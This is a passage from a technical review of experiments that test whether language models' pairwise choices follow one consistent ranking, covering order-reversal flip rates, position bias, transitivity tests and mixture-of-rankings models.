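The experiments in the previous section made one option better or worse. Researchers can instead keep both options fixed and change only something that should not matter, such as the order of the options, their letter labels or the wording of the question. A model that followed one definite ranking without error would make the same choice every time. A change in the model's choice, or flip, can have several causes, so counting flips reveals little. It is more useful to measure how the flip rate depends on how close the two options are.

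An experimenter needs a measure of how close the two options in each pair are, and two versions of the question that differ in only one respect. Reversing the order usually changes the labels too, since the option listed first is normally called "A". To separate the two effects, the experimenter can show each pair four times, once for each combination of which option comes first and which label it gets. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) used this design on three sets of political texts to check how well models' probabilities matched human judgements.

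### Flip rates by closeness in judgements of text

Another part of the same paper gives the clearest curve of how often judgments flip at different degrees of closeness. It repeats seven published political-science studies with newer models. In one of these studies, 1,402 American adults explained how interest rates go up and down, and a model judged which of two explanations showed more knowledge. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave each of the original study's 28,040 pairs to a model called JEV in both orders.

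TypeSafe released JEV in September 2026. The user supplies a passage, a question and a fixed list of answers, and JEV returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. This gives a choice probability for each judgement without repeated sampling. TypeSafe has not published how the model works. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that an ordinary language model restricted to the listed answers could have produced everything they observed.

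| Probability of JEV's chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Pull towards the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.55% | −0.1104 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.46% | −0.0721 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.39% | −0.0263 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% | −0.0079 |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% | −0.0005 |

The last column gives the average effect of position on the probability, and a negative number means JEV leaned towards the explanation listed second. About 84% of the flips come from the bottom group, below 0.50. Pairs above 0.70 make up more than two-thirds of all pairs but less than 2% of the flips.

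Denney and DiGiuseppe do not explain the group below 0.50, but it almost certainly arose because the prompt offered a third answer, that the explanations were "equal or incomparable". With only two answers, the more probable one could never fall below 0.50. With three, JEV could give 0.45 to the first explanation, 0.30 to the second and 0.25 to a tie. The group probably mixes pairs in which the two explanations were almost equally probable with pairs in which JEV favoured one but gave a tie a high probability. The table covers only the 27,367 pairs without a tie. The 2% or so that it leaves out were probably among the closest.

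Random variation explains few of these flips. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent 493 requests a second time, unchanged, JEV picked a different winner in 1.4% of them, compared with 8.8% when they reversed the order.

However, part of the curve's shape follows arithmetically from how JEV picks a winner. It picks the answer with the highest probability, so reversing the order changes the winner only if another answer becomes the most probable. That takes a much larger shift for a pair at 0.90 than for one at 0.55. The experiment adds the finding that reversal rarely shifted the probabilities enough to change a choice above 0.70. Closeness and flips are also measured from the same judgements, so they are not independent.

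### Measuring closeness without any order

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, avoided this problem by asking about each option alone. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, a text and a single possible label for it, such as one of 20 things a bank customer might want, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They converted the results for all 20 labels into one set of probabilities, which cannot depend on the order because the model never saw a list. Then they showed the model the full list in two orders and counted how often its answer changed.

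| Probability of the top label when the model judged labels one at a time | Answers that changed with the order of the list |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | over a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | about 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

The flip rate still falls as the model's confidence rises, which supports the general pattern in the JEV data with a separate measure of closeness. The sizes of these flip rates do not apply to choices between two options, because about 5% of all answers changed when the list had two labels, compared with 17% to 19% when it had 20.

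In the same experiment, an experimenter who read choice probabilities from a single order would have missed most of the near ties. Given the full list, Qwen3-8B looked almost equally confident in the least and most certain groups, with average probabilities of 93% and 99.5% for its top answer. But its answers in the least certain group were about five times as likely to change.

Some newer models may carry the same risk. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European parties was more right-wing, 74% of the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% for JEV. Few pairs look close when probabilities are as extreme as Luna's, so asking in both orders is a useful check on them.

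### Why one error rate for all pairs does not fit

The simplest way to treat flips as noise is to assume that every comparison has the same chance of error. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, assumes that the texts have a correct ranking and that the model picks the worse text with a fixed probability ε. Reversing the order then produces a flip when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). A second version allows different error rates depending on whether the better text comes first or second. Li fitted both versions to six models, and the two rates were generally similar.

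The JEV data, which Li's paper does not cover, do not fit a fixed error rate. The overall flip rate of 8.8% implies an ε of about 4.6%. If that rate applied to every pair, the 12,103 pairs above 0.95 would contain more than 1,000 flips, but they contain none. A single error rate can summarise how often a model contradicts itself on a given set of texts, but not which pairs it contradicts itself on. Thurstone's kind of noise, in which close pairs flip more often than distant ones, fits much better.

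Li's method also assumes that the texts have a definite ranking, so it counts every flip as a mistake. One of Li's five sets of texts consists of 100 paragraphs of meaningless invented words. These probably have no correct order of quality, so a flip between two of them may not be a mistake.

### Near-equal scores with unstable verdicts

Another way to measure closeness is to have the model score each option separately. In the study of closely matched answers described earlier, Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and score every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the model's majority verdict on the same question, and for each model the figure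 was above 20% on eight questions.

Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can turn a weak or non-existent preference into an unstable verdict. That is plausible for the questions with the least stable verdicts, but many verdicts were stable despite the small gaps in score. On the median question, only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 6% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the majority, and each model was unanimous on at least eight questions. The scoring scale may explain the small gaps, because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When scores are that close to the maximum, two answers can get almost the same score even if the model consistently finds one better.

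Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. The test covered only ten questions, with 20 answers per prompt, so chance could explain some of the changes. If a model is evenly split on a pair, the majorities in two separate samples will differ about half the time even when the prompt stays the same.

All these experiments measure judgements of text, such as which explanation shows more knowledge or what a message is about. They support the method of sorting flips by how close the options are, but they are not evidence of how finely a model ranks things it values. Buchanan and Foster's investment experiment comes nearer to being such evidence, since models chose by position more often as the portfolios got closer in value.

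### Five versions of the same conflict between values

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) looked for instability in choices between values. Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero. Part of the study used ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). For each pair of values, the prompt specified a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model then invented a dilemma that fit these conditions and chose one of the two values. Lee collected five versions of every combination.

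All five versions led to the same choice in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Lee repeated some of the prompts three or four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how a dilemma is framed and much less from random variation.

Comparing these two sets of figures directly exaggerates the difference, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. If five answers split 4 to 1, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and if they split 3 to 2, six do. Given the published shares, two versions of a dilemma must therefore disagree between 12% and 26% of the time. Repeating a prompt changed the choice 1.4% to 8.3% of the time, so Lee's conclusion still holds, but the gap is smaller.

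Lee also reports that at least three of the five versions agreed in every case, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But any five choices between two options include at least three that match, so a model choosing at random would get the same result.

Across pairs of values, agreement was lowest for pairs such as security and universalism and almost complete for pairs such as hedonism and universalism. Lee explains this with Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle with related values next to each other, and describes security and universalism as adjacent. But in the order Lee's paper gives for the circle, security is farther from universalism (four steps) than hedonism is (three steps).

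The models' own rankings explain this better. Seven of the eight models chose security and universalism most often, and most of the models ranked hedonism last or close to last. The choices were therefore least stable between values that the models ranked close together, as they were in the judgements of text.

The design still does not show what causes the disagreements. The model writes a new dilemma each time, so the five versions are different questions rather than rewordings of one. Security might mean preventing an attack in one version and protecting a password in another, and a model with a perfectly definite ranking of outcomes could reasonably choose security in only one of them. Lee balanced the positions of the options across the whole set of questions, but if the positions also varied among the five versions of a dilemma, position bias would add to the disagreement.

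### Changing what the choice is for

Making the choice part of a task is a larger change. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to five models in five contexts. The model received the question either alone or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

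The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to higher life expectancy. It repeated each question 20 times per context and kept only the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed, about 80% of the total, which removed many of the choices that depended on position. It then tested, for each trait, whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts.

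The choices differed significantly in 37% of these tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, they ran similar tests on two other changes:

| What changed for Llama 3.3 70B | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance. The temperature result is no higher than that, and three of 30 is too few to show that the wording mattered. The effect of context is much too large to be due to chance.

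The second experiment used 50 outcomes modelled on those of Mazeika and colleagues and fitted a separate Thurstone scale in each context. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. On average, outcomes about animals moved 3.1 places, those about human life 2.9, and world events such as a nuclear war 1.4.

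Trhlik and colleagues explain these differences by how firmly each subject is anchored in objective facts. The differences could also arise because outcomes are closer in value in some subjects than in others. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes are a death averted or a year of life added in one of seven regions of the world, and a model may value many of these almost equally. A small shift in value can reorder such outcomes but would leave nuclear war at the bottom. Separating the two explanations would require comparing subjects whose outcomes are equally far apart on the fitted scale.

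Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio of two outcomes' fitted values depended on the context. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread must be noise, since five noisy estimates of the same ratio would also differ.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that placing software-engineering material before their questions barely changed the fitted values of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, however much of it they included. That material was unrelated to the choice, whereas the contexts Trhlik and colleagues used gave the choice a purpose and an audience.

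For the same reason, a change in a model's choice between contexts is not necessarily a fault. A person may prefer one restaurant for a business lunch and another for an anniversary. Moving from a news article to a Reddit post may likewise be a reason to choose differently, whereas swapping the labels "A" and "B" is not. A model's preferences could also stay the same while its answers change to fit what it predicts different readers expect. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish this from a real change in preferences. Their results still count against the idea that answers to a bare question reveal one ranking that the model applies to every task.

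These results also bear on whether a split answer to a bare question comes from a mixture of rankings. If the model drew at random from the rankings it uses in the other four contexts, its answers to the bare question should fall among its answers in those contexts. In the country experiment, all five models leaned more towards richer countries on the bare question than they did on average across contexts, and Trhlik and colleagues place the bare question near one end of the range. The bare question therefore looks more like a separate context than a mixture of the other four, although the model could still be mixing rankings from contexts that nobody tested. Trhlik and colleagues have released the individual choices, so one could check whether pairs that split evenly on the bare question get more one-sided answers once the context is fixed.

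### Does always picking "A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects differently, proposing that the models they studied have learned to express indifference with a fixed letter when the prompt does not let them call a tie. When a model had no strong preference between two options after averaging over both orders, it often gave the same letter in both. In a small random sample of such pairs, GPT-4o mostly picked "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly picked "B".

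To test this, they fitted utility scales to many models' choices, with and without averaging over the two orders. The averaged scales gave better predictions, which they call strong evidence that order effects are a way models have learned to indicate neutrality.

But ordinary position bias would produce the same improvement. Suppose a model has a definite ranking, and listing an option first adds 3 to the log-odds of the model choosing it. The table shows this effect on the choice between money and a car, with invented values for the three sums that Mazeika and colleagues used.

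| Sum offered | Log-odds of taking the money, without bias | Takes the money when it is first | Takes the money when it is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −5 | 12% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| $3,000 | 0.5 | 97% | 8% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 5 | over 99.9% | 88% | 94% |

This model usually picks the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, in either order. When the choice is between the car and $3,000, it usually picks whichever option is labelled "A". It reproduces GPT-4o's behaviour even though it slightly prefers $3,000 to the car rather than being indifferent. Averaging would improve the fit here too, because it cancels the effect of position. The test also doesn't show that any model learned this habit as a way to signal a tie, because it doesn't compare models before and after training.

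The two explanations make different predictions away from the tie. If a model uses position only to break ties, position should have no effect when the sum is $10,000. If the model has a constant position bias, position should shift the log-odds by the same amount at every sum. An experimenter could measure this shift from the token probabilities even if the chosen letter never changed.

Denney and DiGiuseppe did not make this check, but the JEV results allow a rough version of it. If position added a small constant shift to the log-odds, it would change a probability p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so its effect at 0.90 would be a little over a third of its effect at 0.60. In the table of JEV's judgements, the effect was only about a ninth as large in the 0.85 to 0.95 group as in the 0.50 to 0.70 group. Position therefore seems to have mattered more near ties than a constant bias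 would predict, which partly supports the idea of a tie-breaker.

JEV did not use one fixed tie-breaker, though. In a second study, on which of two predictions was more uncertain, its flip rate was nearly the same, at 8.5%, but its average preference for either position almost disappeared, so the flips must have gone about equally in both directions. That does not look like a single learned signal for a tie, although a model that judges texts may behave differently from one that chooses between outcomes.

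Even a model that used position only to break ties might not be indifferent, since a chooser with an incomplete preference might do the same. An exact tie would hold at only one sum, so if GPT-4o kept answering "A" in both orders from $2,000 to $6,000, for example, indifference could not explain the whole range. A gap, a threshold or position bias would become more likely. Mazeika and colleagues tried only three sums, so the width of the actual range is unknown.

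## Tests of whether one ranking could have produced the choices

Experiments on order and wording test one pair at a time. A ranking also links the pairs, because anyone who ranks a car above $3,000 and $3,000 above a holiday must also rank the car above the holiday. Researchers can use these links to test whether a model's choices could have come from one ranking, or from several, without first fitting a scale of value. Two studies from 2026 that ran such tests seem to contradict each other. Wasson and colleagues found that few sets of moral choices fit a mixture of rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture often predicts a model's choices better than one ranking does.

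### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Transitivity is a rule about definite preferences, so researchers have to restate it for choice probabilities. Suppose a chooser picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. There are three usual versions of the rule:

- Weak transitivity requires the chooser to pick x over z at least half the time.
- Moderate transitivity requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(x over y) and P(y over z).
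- Strong transitivity requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the larger of them.

If the car beats the money 70% of the time and the money beats the holiday 80% of the time, the car must beat the holiday at least 50% of the time under weak transitivity, 70% under moderate transitivity and 80% under strong transitivity. Choices that satisfy a stricter version also satisfy the looser ones, as *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) sets out. Weak transitivity is the same as ordinary transitivity of the majority choices, according to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026).

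The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the standard Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models satisfy strong transitivity. People's choices often violate it, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes it as a very demanding condition that numerous experiments have refuted. For example, the Caltech students who chose between lotteries picked the improved lottery over the safer one 95% of the time. Strong transitivity requires them to pick it over the risky one at least as often, but they did so only 78% of the time.

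### Mixtures of rankings

If a chooser instead draws one of several rankings at random for each choice, P(x over y) is the share of draws that put x above y. If 80% of draws put the car above the money and 90% put the money above the holiday, at least 70% must do both, and all of those put the car above the holiday. The general rule is called the triangle inequality:

> P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

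The human study *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains that, with up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every set of three options satisfies this inequality. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet other conditions.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat weak transitivity and random draws from several rankings as two different ways of allowing for variable choices. Neither condition implies the other. Wasson and colleagues give an example in each direction, applied here to the car, the money and the holiday:

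| Car over money | Money over holiday | Car over holiday | Fits one ranking (weak transitivity) | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | Yes |

In the top row, no majority choice goes against the ranking car, money, holiday. But a mixture would have to consist entirely of rankings that put the car above the money and the money above the holiday, so the car would beat the holiday every time. The bottom row is a majority circle, since the holiday beats the car 60% of the time. These four rankings produce it:

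| Ranking, best to worst | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Car, money, holiday | 40% |
| Money, holiday, car | 20% |
| Holiday, car, money | 20% |
| Holiday, money, car | 20% |

Each ranking is transitive, and the circle appears only when the draws are added up. Elections can produce the same kind of circle even when each voter's opinions are consistent. Chawla and colleagues trace this problem back to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull.

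In a random utility model, each random draw of values puts the options in some order. Thurstone's judge, who has one definite ranking and some noise, therefore also counts as a mixture of rankings. This means a chooser can pass the mixture test without having several rankings, and a failure is evidence against Thurstone's model as well.

The two tests also treat near ties in opposite ways. Weak transitivity depends only on which side of one half each probability falls, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one, and probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 already form a circle. The triangle inequality holds for any three probabilities between one third and two thirds, so three near ties cannot violate it. It is strict when choices are almost certain. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 look like a nearly perfect ranking, but no mixture of rankings fits them exactly because 0.99 + 0.99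 − 0.97 is 1.01, which is above the limit of 1.

### Seven moral principles in 60 choice sets

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each scenario violates one of them. For example, a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats violates physical care, and a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty. The scenarios form six groups of seven, ordered from most to least severe. Each group has 21 possible pairs, and five models judged every pair in both orders. This gave 60 choice sets, each containing one model's 21 probabilities for one severity level and one order. The probabilities came from the first token of the answer, so they contain no sampling noise.

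For each set, the researchers checked weak transitivity, which they call fitting a single ranking. They then checked whether one ranking had at least 90% support in every pair. This test is stricter than the 0.9 rule in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, an earlier study of gambles by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026). That rule applies only when two of the three probabilities reach 0.9, so a model that split every pair evenly would pass it. For the mixture test, a computer searched for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

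| Model (12 sets each) | Fits one ranking | Fits one ranking at 0.9 | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable order. But the 60% pass rate is better than it sounds, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triples of principles is circular. A model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would pass only 0.24% of the time. The published tables list 39 circular triples in the 24 failing sets, which is only 1.9% of the 2,100 triples in the study. Mazeika and colleagues also found few circular triples, with a rate below 1% for their largest models.

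Near ties may account for some of the circles, since a circle can appear when a choice probability shifts by one or two percentage points across one half. The paper doesn't report how far the probabilities in the circular choices were from one half. However, GPT-5.2's only two failures, and two of DeepSeek's three, involved the same three scenarios in both orders: a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. This overlap suggests that the scenarios themselves contributed to the failures. The released probabilities would show whether these choices were also near ties.

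At the 0.9 level, one near tie is enough to fail a set. A model could rank five principles firmly, value the other two equally and still fail, so the 13% figure depends as much on how decisively models choose as on whether their choices fit one ranking.

A count from the published tables gives 13 sets that passed both the one-ranking and mixture tests, 23 that fit one ranking but no mixture, and 24 that fit neither. No set showed the pattern that would have pointed most clearly to several rankings, which is fitting a mixture but not one ranking. The 23 sets that fit one ranking but no mixture are also a problem for Thurstone's kind of noise, because explaining them would require a ranking with separate error rates for different pairs, or something else that no random utility model allows.

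Some of these 23 failures may be tiny. At least three of the eight sets that passed at the 0.9 level failed the mixture test. Every pair in those sets is at least 90% certain, so no triple can exceed the triangle limit by more than 0.1. The paper doesn't report how far each set missed, and it leaves the test's numerical tolerance blank. The 22% is therefore the share of sets that fit a mixture almost exactly, and it doesn't show how many others came close.

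### Rankings that turn over with the order

Reversing the order of the scenarios had a much larger effect than any near miss. Wasson and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and severity level, and the reversal changed the ranking or the list of circles in 26 of them. In eight, it changed whether the choices fit one ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none.

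Grok's choices can pass these tests even when its ranking depends on the order of the scenarios. With the most severe scenarios in their original order, Grok ranked a man who keeps his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven and the ambassador's joke as the least bad. Reversing the order almost exactly reversed the ranking, with the joke now worst and the man who confines his wife least bad. The choices from the reversed order still passed all three tests, including the one at 0.9.

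A ranking reverses like this only if the model gives the same digit, "1" or "2", for most pairs in both orders. Position bias has this effect, and it can even look like a perfect ranking. If an experimenter always lists scenarios in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" always picks the scenario that comes earlier. Its choices are transitive and completely firm, and they fit a mixture of rankings because a single ranking is the simplest mixture.

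If the order of the options varies at random from pair to pair, position bias creates circular preferences. A model that always answers "1" then in effect chooses at random, which makes a quarter of all triples circular on average. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, those with a strong position bias were more likely to have circular preferences. More capable models had fewer, with a correlation of −0.67 on items from the question site Quora. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and on a second set of items, GDPval, it was only −0.25 and not significant. The source of a circular preference matters when testing whether a model has a definite ranking, because choosing by position does not rank the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* nevertheless treats the figures that include every model as more representative, on the grounds that the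 source should not matter.

### A ranking that appears only after averaging

Wasson and colleagues also ran the tests on averages. For each pair of principles, they averaged a model's 12 probabilities, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. The averages for four of the five models fit both one ranking and a mixture, though none did so at the 0.9 level. All four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's averages fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities did. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, meaning an order that comes from the averaging.

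The mathematics explains part of it. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can never spoil a fit to a mixture. It can create one, because it tends to pull probabilities towards one half, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. Averaging can also do the opposite to a single ranking, as another example from Wasson and colleagues shows:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority ranking |
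|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | x, y, z |
| Another set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | y, z, x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None, a circle |

Wasson and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that an averaged ranking guides each separate choice, though their evidence is slightly weaker than they claim. They write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears twice in their tables, at the fourth severity level in both orders.

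They also averaged over both orders, which cancels position bias, and over severity levels, which merges choices about different scenarios. If the averaged ranking came mainly from cancelling position bias, it could reflect a real order that the bias had hidden, but if it came from merging scenarios, it describes a general tendency that may not determine the choice in any particular case. Averaging only the two orders at each severity level would leave 30 sets to test, and the released data would allow this.

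### The strong-transitivity deficit

Chawla and colleagues measured how far choices depart from strong transitivity. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks were matters of opinion: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice, based on the Moral Machine survey. The other two had correct answers: which US city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The models answered all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, under four wordings and in both orders.

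The researchers sorted the items in each task by their Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against all the others. For any three items i, j and k in that order, the deficit is

> max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k), or zero if this is negative

They averaged this over all 19,600 triples. Chance produces some deficit in any finite sample. To estimate how much, they fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between two items' Borda counts, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, and calculated the deficit in each.

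The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so differences between prompts could not produce the result. The excess remained significant in all 27 combinations of model and task that they list. Its median ranged from 0.0002, which is practically zero, to 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple.

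These controls do not rule out a preference for certain label letters as a cause of the deficit. The two options had random letters as labels, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the program drew the letters once for each pair and kept them for every wording and order. A model that favours some letters would therefore lean toward the same option each time that pair appeared.

How disorderly a model looks also depends on the simulated chooser it is compared with. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the film triples were circular, fewer than the 16.1% to 19.9% that their simulated chooser, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same choices, would produce. They collected only about one answer per pair, so the simulated chooser produced many circles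 by chance, while the real models, at temperature zero, mostly repeated themselves. Chawla and colleagues had several answers for every pair and condition, which reduces the effect of chance and makes small, systematic departures easier to detect. The same model could therefore look unusually orderly in the film study and disorderly in Chawla and colleagues' study.

### A single noisy scale that fails the test

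Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the choices, and they state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. That is true only if every option has the same kind of independent noise. Suppose three options, X, Y and Z, have Thurstone values that fluctuate independently, with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Thurstone's formula gives

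> P(X over Y) = Φ(1/0.14) ≈ 1.00
> P(Y over Z) = Φ(1/5.0) ≈ 0.58
> P(X over Z) = Φ(2/5.0) ≈ 0.66

Strong transitivity requires X to beat Z nearly every time, but X beats Z only 66% of the time. The majority choices still follow a single ranking, the order of the options' mean values. Strong transitivity fails because Z's value varies so much that Z often beats options with higher means.

The deficit measure would detect this violation in a larger set of options. With only three options, Z has a higher Borda count than Y, and sorting by Borda count hides the violation. Adding a fourth option with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the Borda counts in the same order as the means. The average deficit over the four triples is then 0.086, close to the largest excess that Chawla and colleagues found.

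Noise with other shapes can make majority choices circular. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that independent and identical noise guarantees weak transitivity, and they use four unusual dice to show that it can fail when the noise isn't identical. Die A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time, even though the dice are independent and every roll is a definite number. This can't happen with bell-shaped noise, as in Thurstone's formula, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

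The deficit therefore lets us reject a single scale with equal, independent noise, but not the scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives every outcome its own variance, or a scale on which similar options share their noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

### Fitting several rankings

To model several rankings directly, Chawla and colleagues gave each model up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores, called components. For every answer, the model is assumed to draw component k with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows that component's scores θ:

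> P(i over j in component k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))

The coin toss accounts for models sometimes refusing to choose in hard cases and stating that they are picking at random. It also limits how certain any choice can be. If α is 0.2, even the best item beats the worst only 90% of the time.

The researchers summarise each fit by an effective number of components, in which minor components count for less. Two components with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

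| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The counts near 5 are the least reliable. The fit allows at most five components, and in simulations with five true components, it recovered the smaller components less accurately. Four of the 28 fits also failed the researchers' convergence checks.

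On the Moral Machine, some components are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has one component, which spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. People's answers to the original survey split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's, while the second, with 26%, spares doctors and executives instead. Gemma 3 12B's components make less sense as moral outlooks, since one spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

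The number of components is only weakly related to the deficit that motivated the mixture model. Across the 27 combinations of language model and task with published deficits, the correlation between the number of components and the excess deficit is about 0.3. Eight of the 28 fits had effectively only one component, yet all eight combinations showed a significant deficit, and OLMo's deficit on half-lives, at 0.077, was among the largest of all. The fitted mixture therefore does not explain the violations of strong transitivity in those eight cases.

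### Several components for questions with one right answer

Cities have only one true order by population, but describing the answers of four of the seven models required two or more components. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's heaviest component ranks it 41st out of 50, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple components as confusion about particular items in factual tasks and as plural values in moral ones. The fit provides no basis for this distinction, because the same formula produces both. Several components on the Moral Machine could reflect several moral outlooks or confusion about a few of the pedestrians.

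Denver also resembles option Z in the three-option example. Z's fluctuating value puts it above both X and Y in 34% of draws, between them in 8% and below both in 58%. Fitting a mixture model to those choices could produce two main rankings that disagree about Z, although the choices come from a single scale with one very noisy option.

How often the model picks Denver over cities of different sizes could help to separate these accounts. If the model ranks Denver either third or 41st, it should pick Denver at about the same rate against every city between those places. If it has a single uncertain estimate of Denver's size, with a bell-shaped spread, it should pick Denver steadily more often as the rival cities get smaller.

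### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A mixture model with five sets of scores always describes the data it was fitted to at least as well as a model with one. Chawla and colleagues therefore left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice probabilities from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

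This is better evidence for several rankings than the deficit is, because it tests the mixture itself. But Chawla and colleagues' own counts don't support their explanation for the small gains on jokes and populations, which is that those fits have nearly one component. OLMo has 4.9 effective components for populations and 3.5 for jokes. Of the other six models, three have more than two for populations, and four have at least 1.6 for jokes. Evidently, a fit can have extra components that add little to its predictions.

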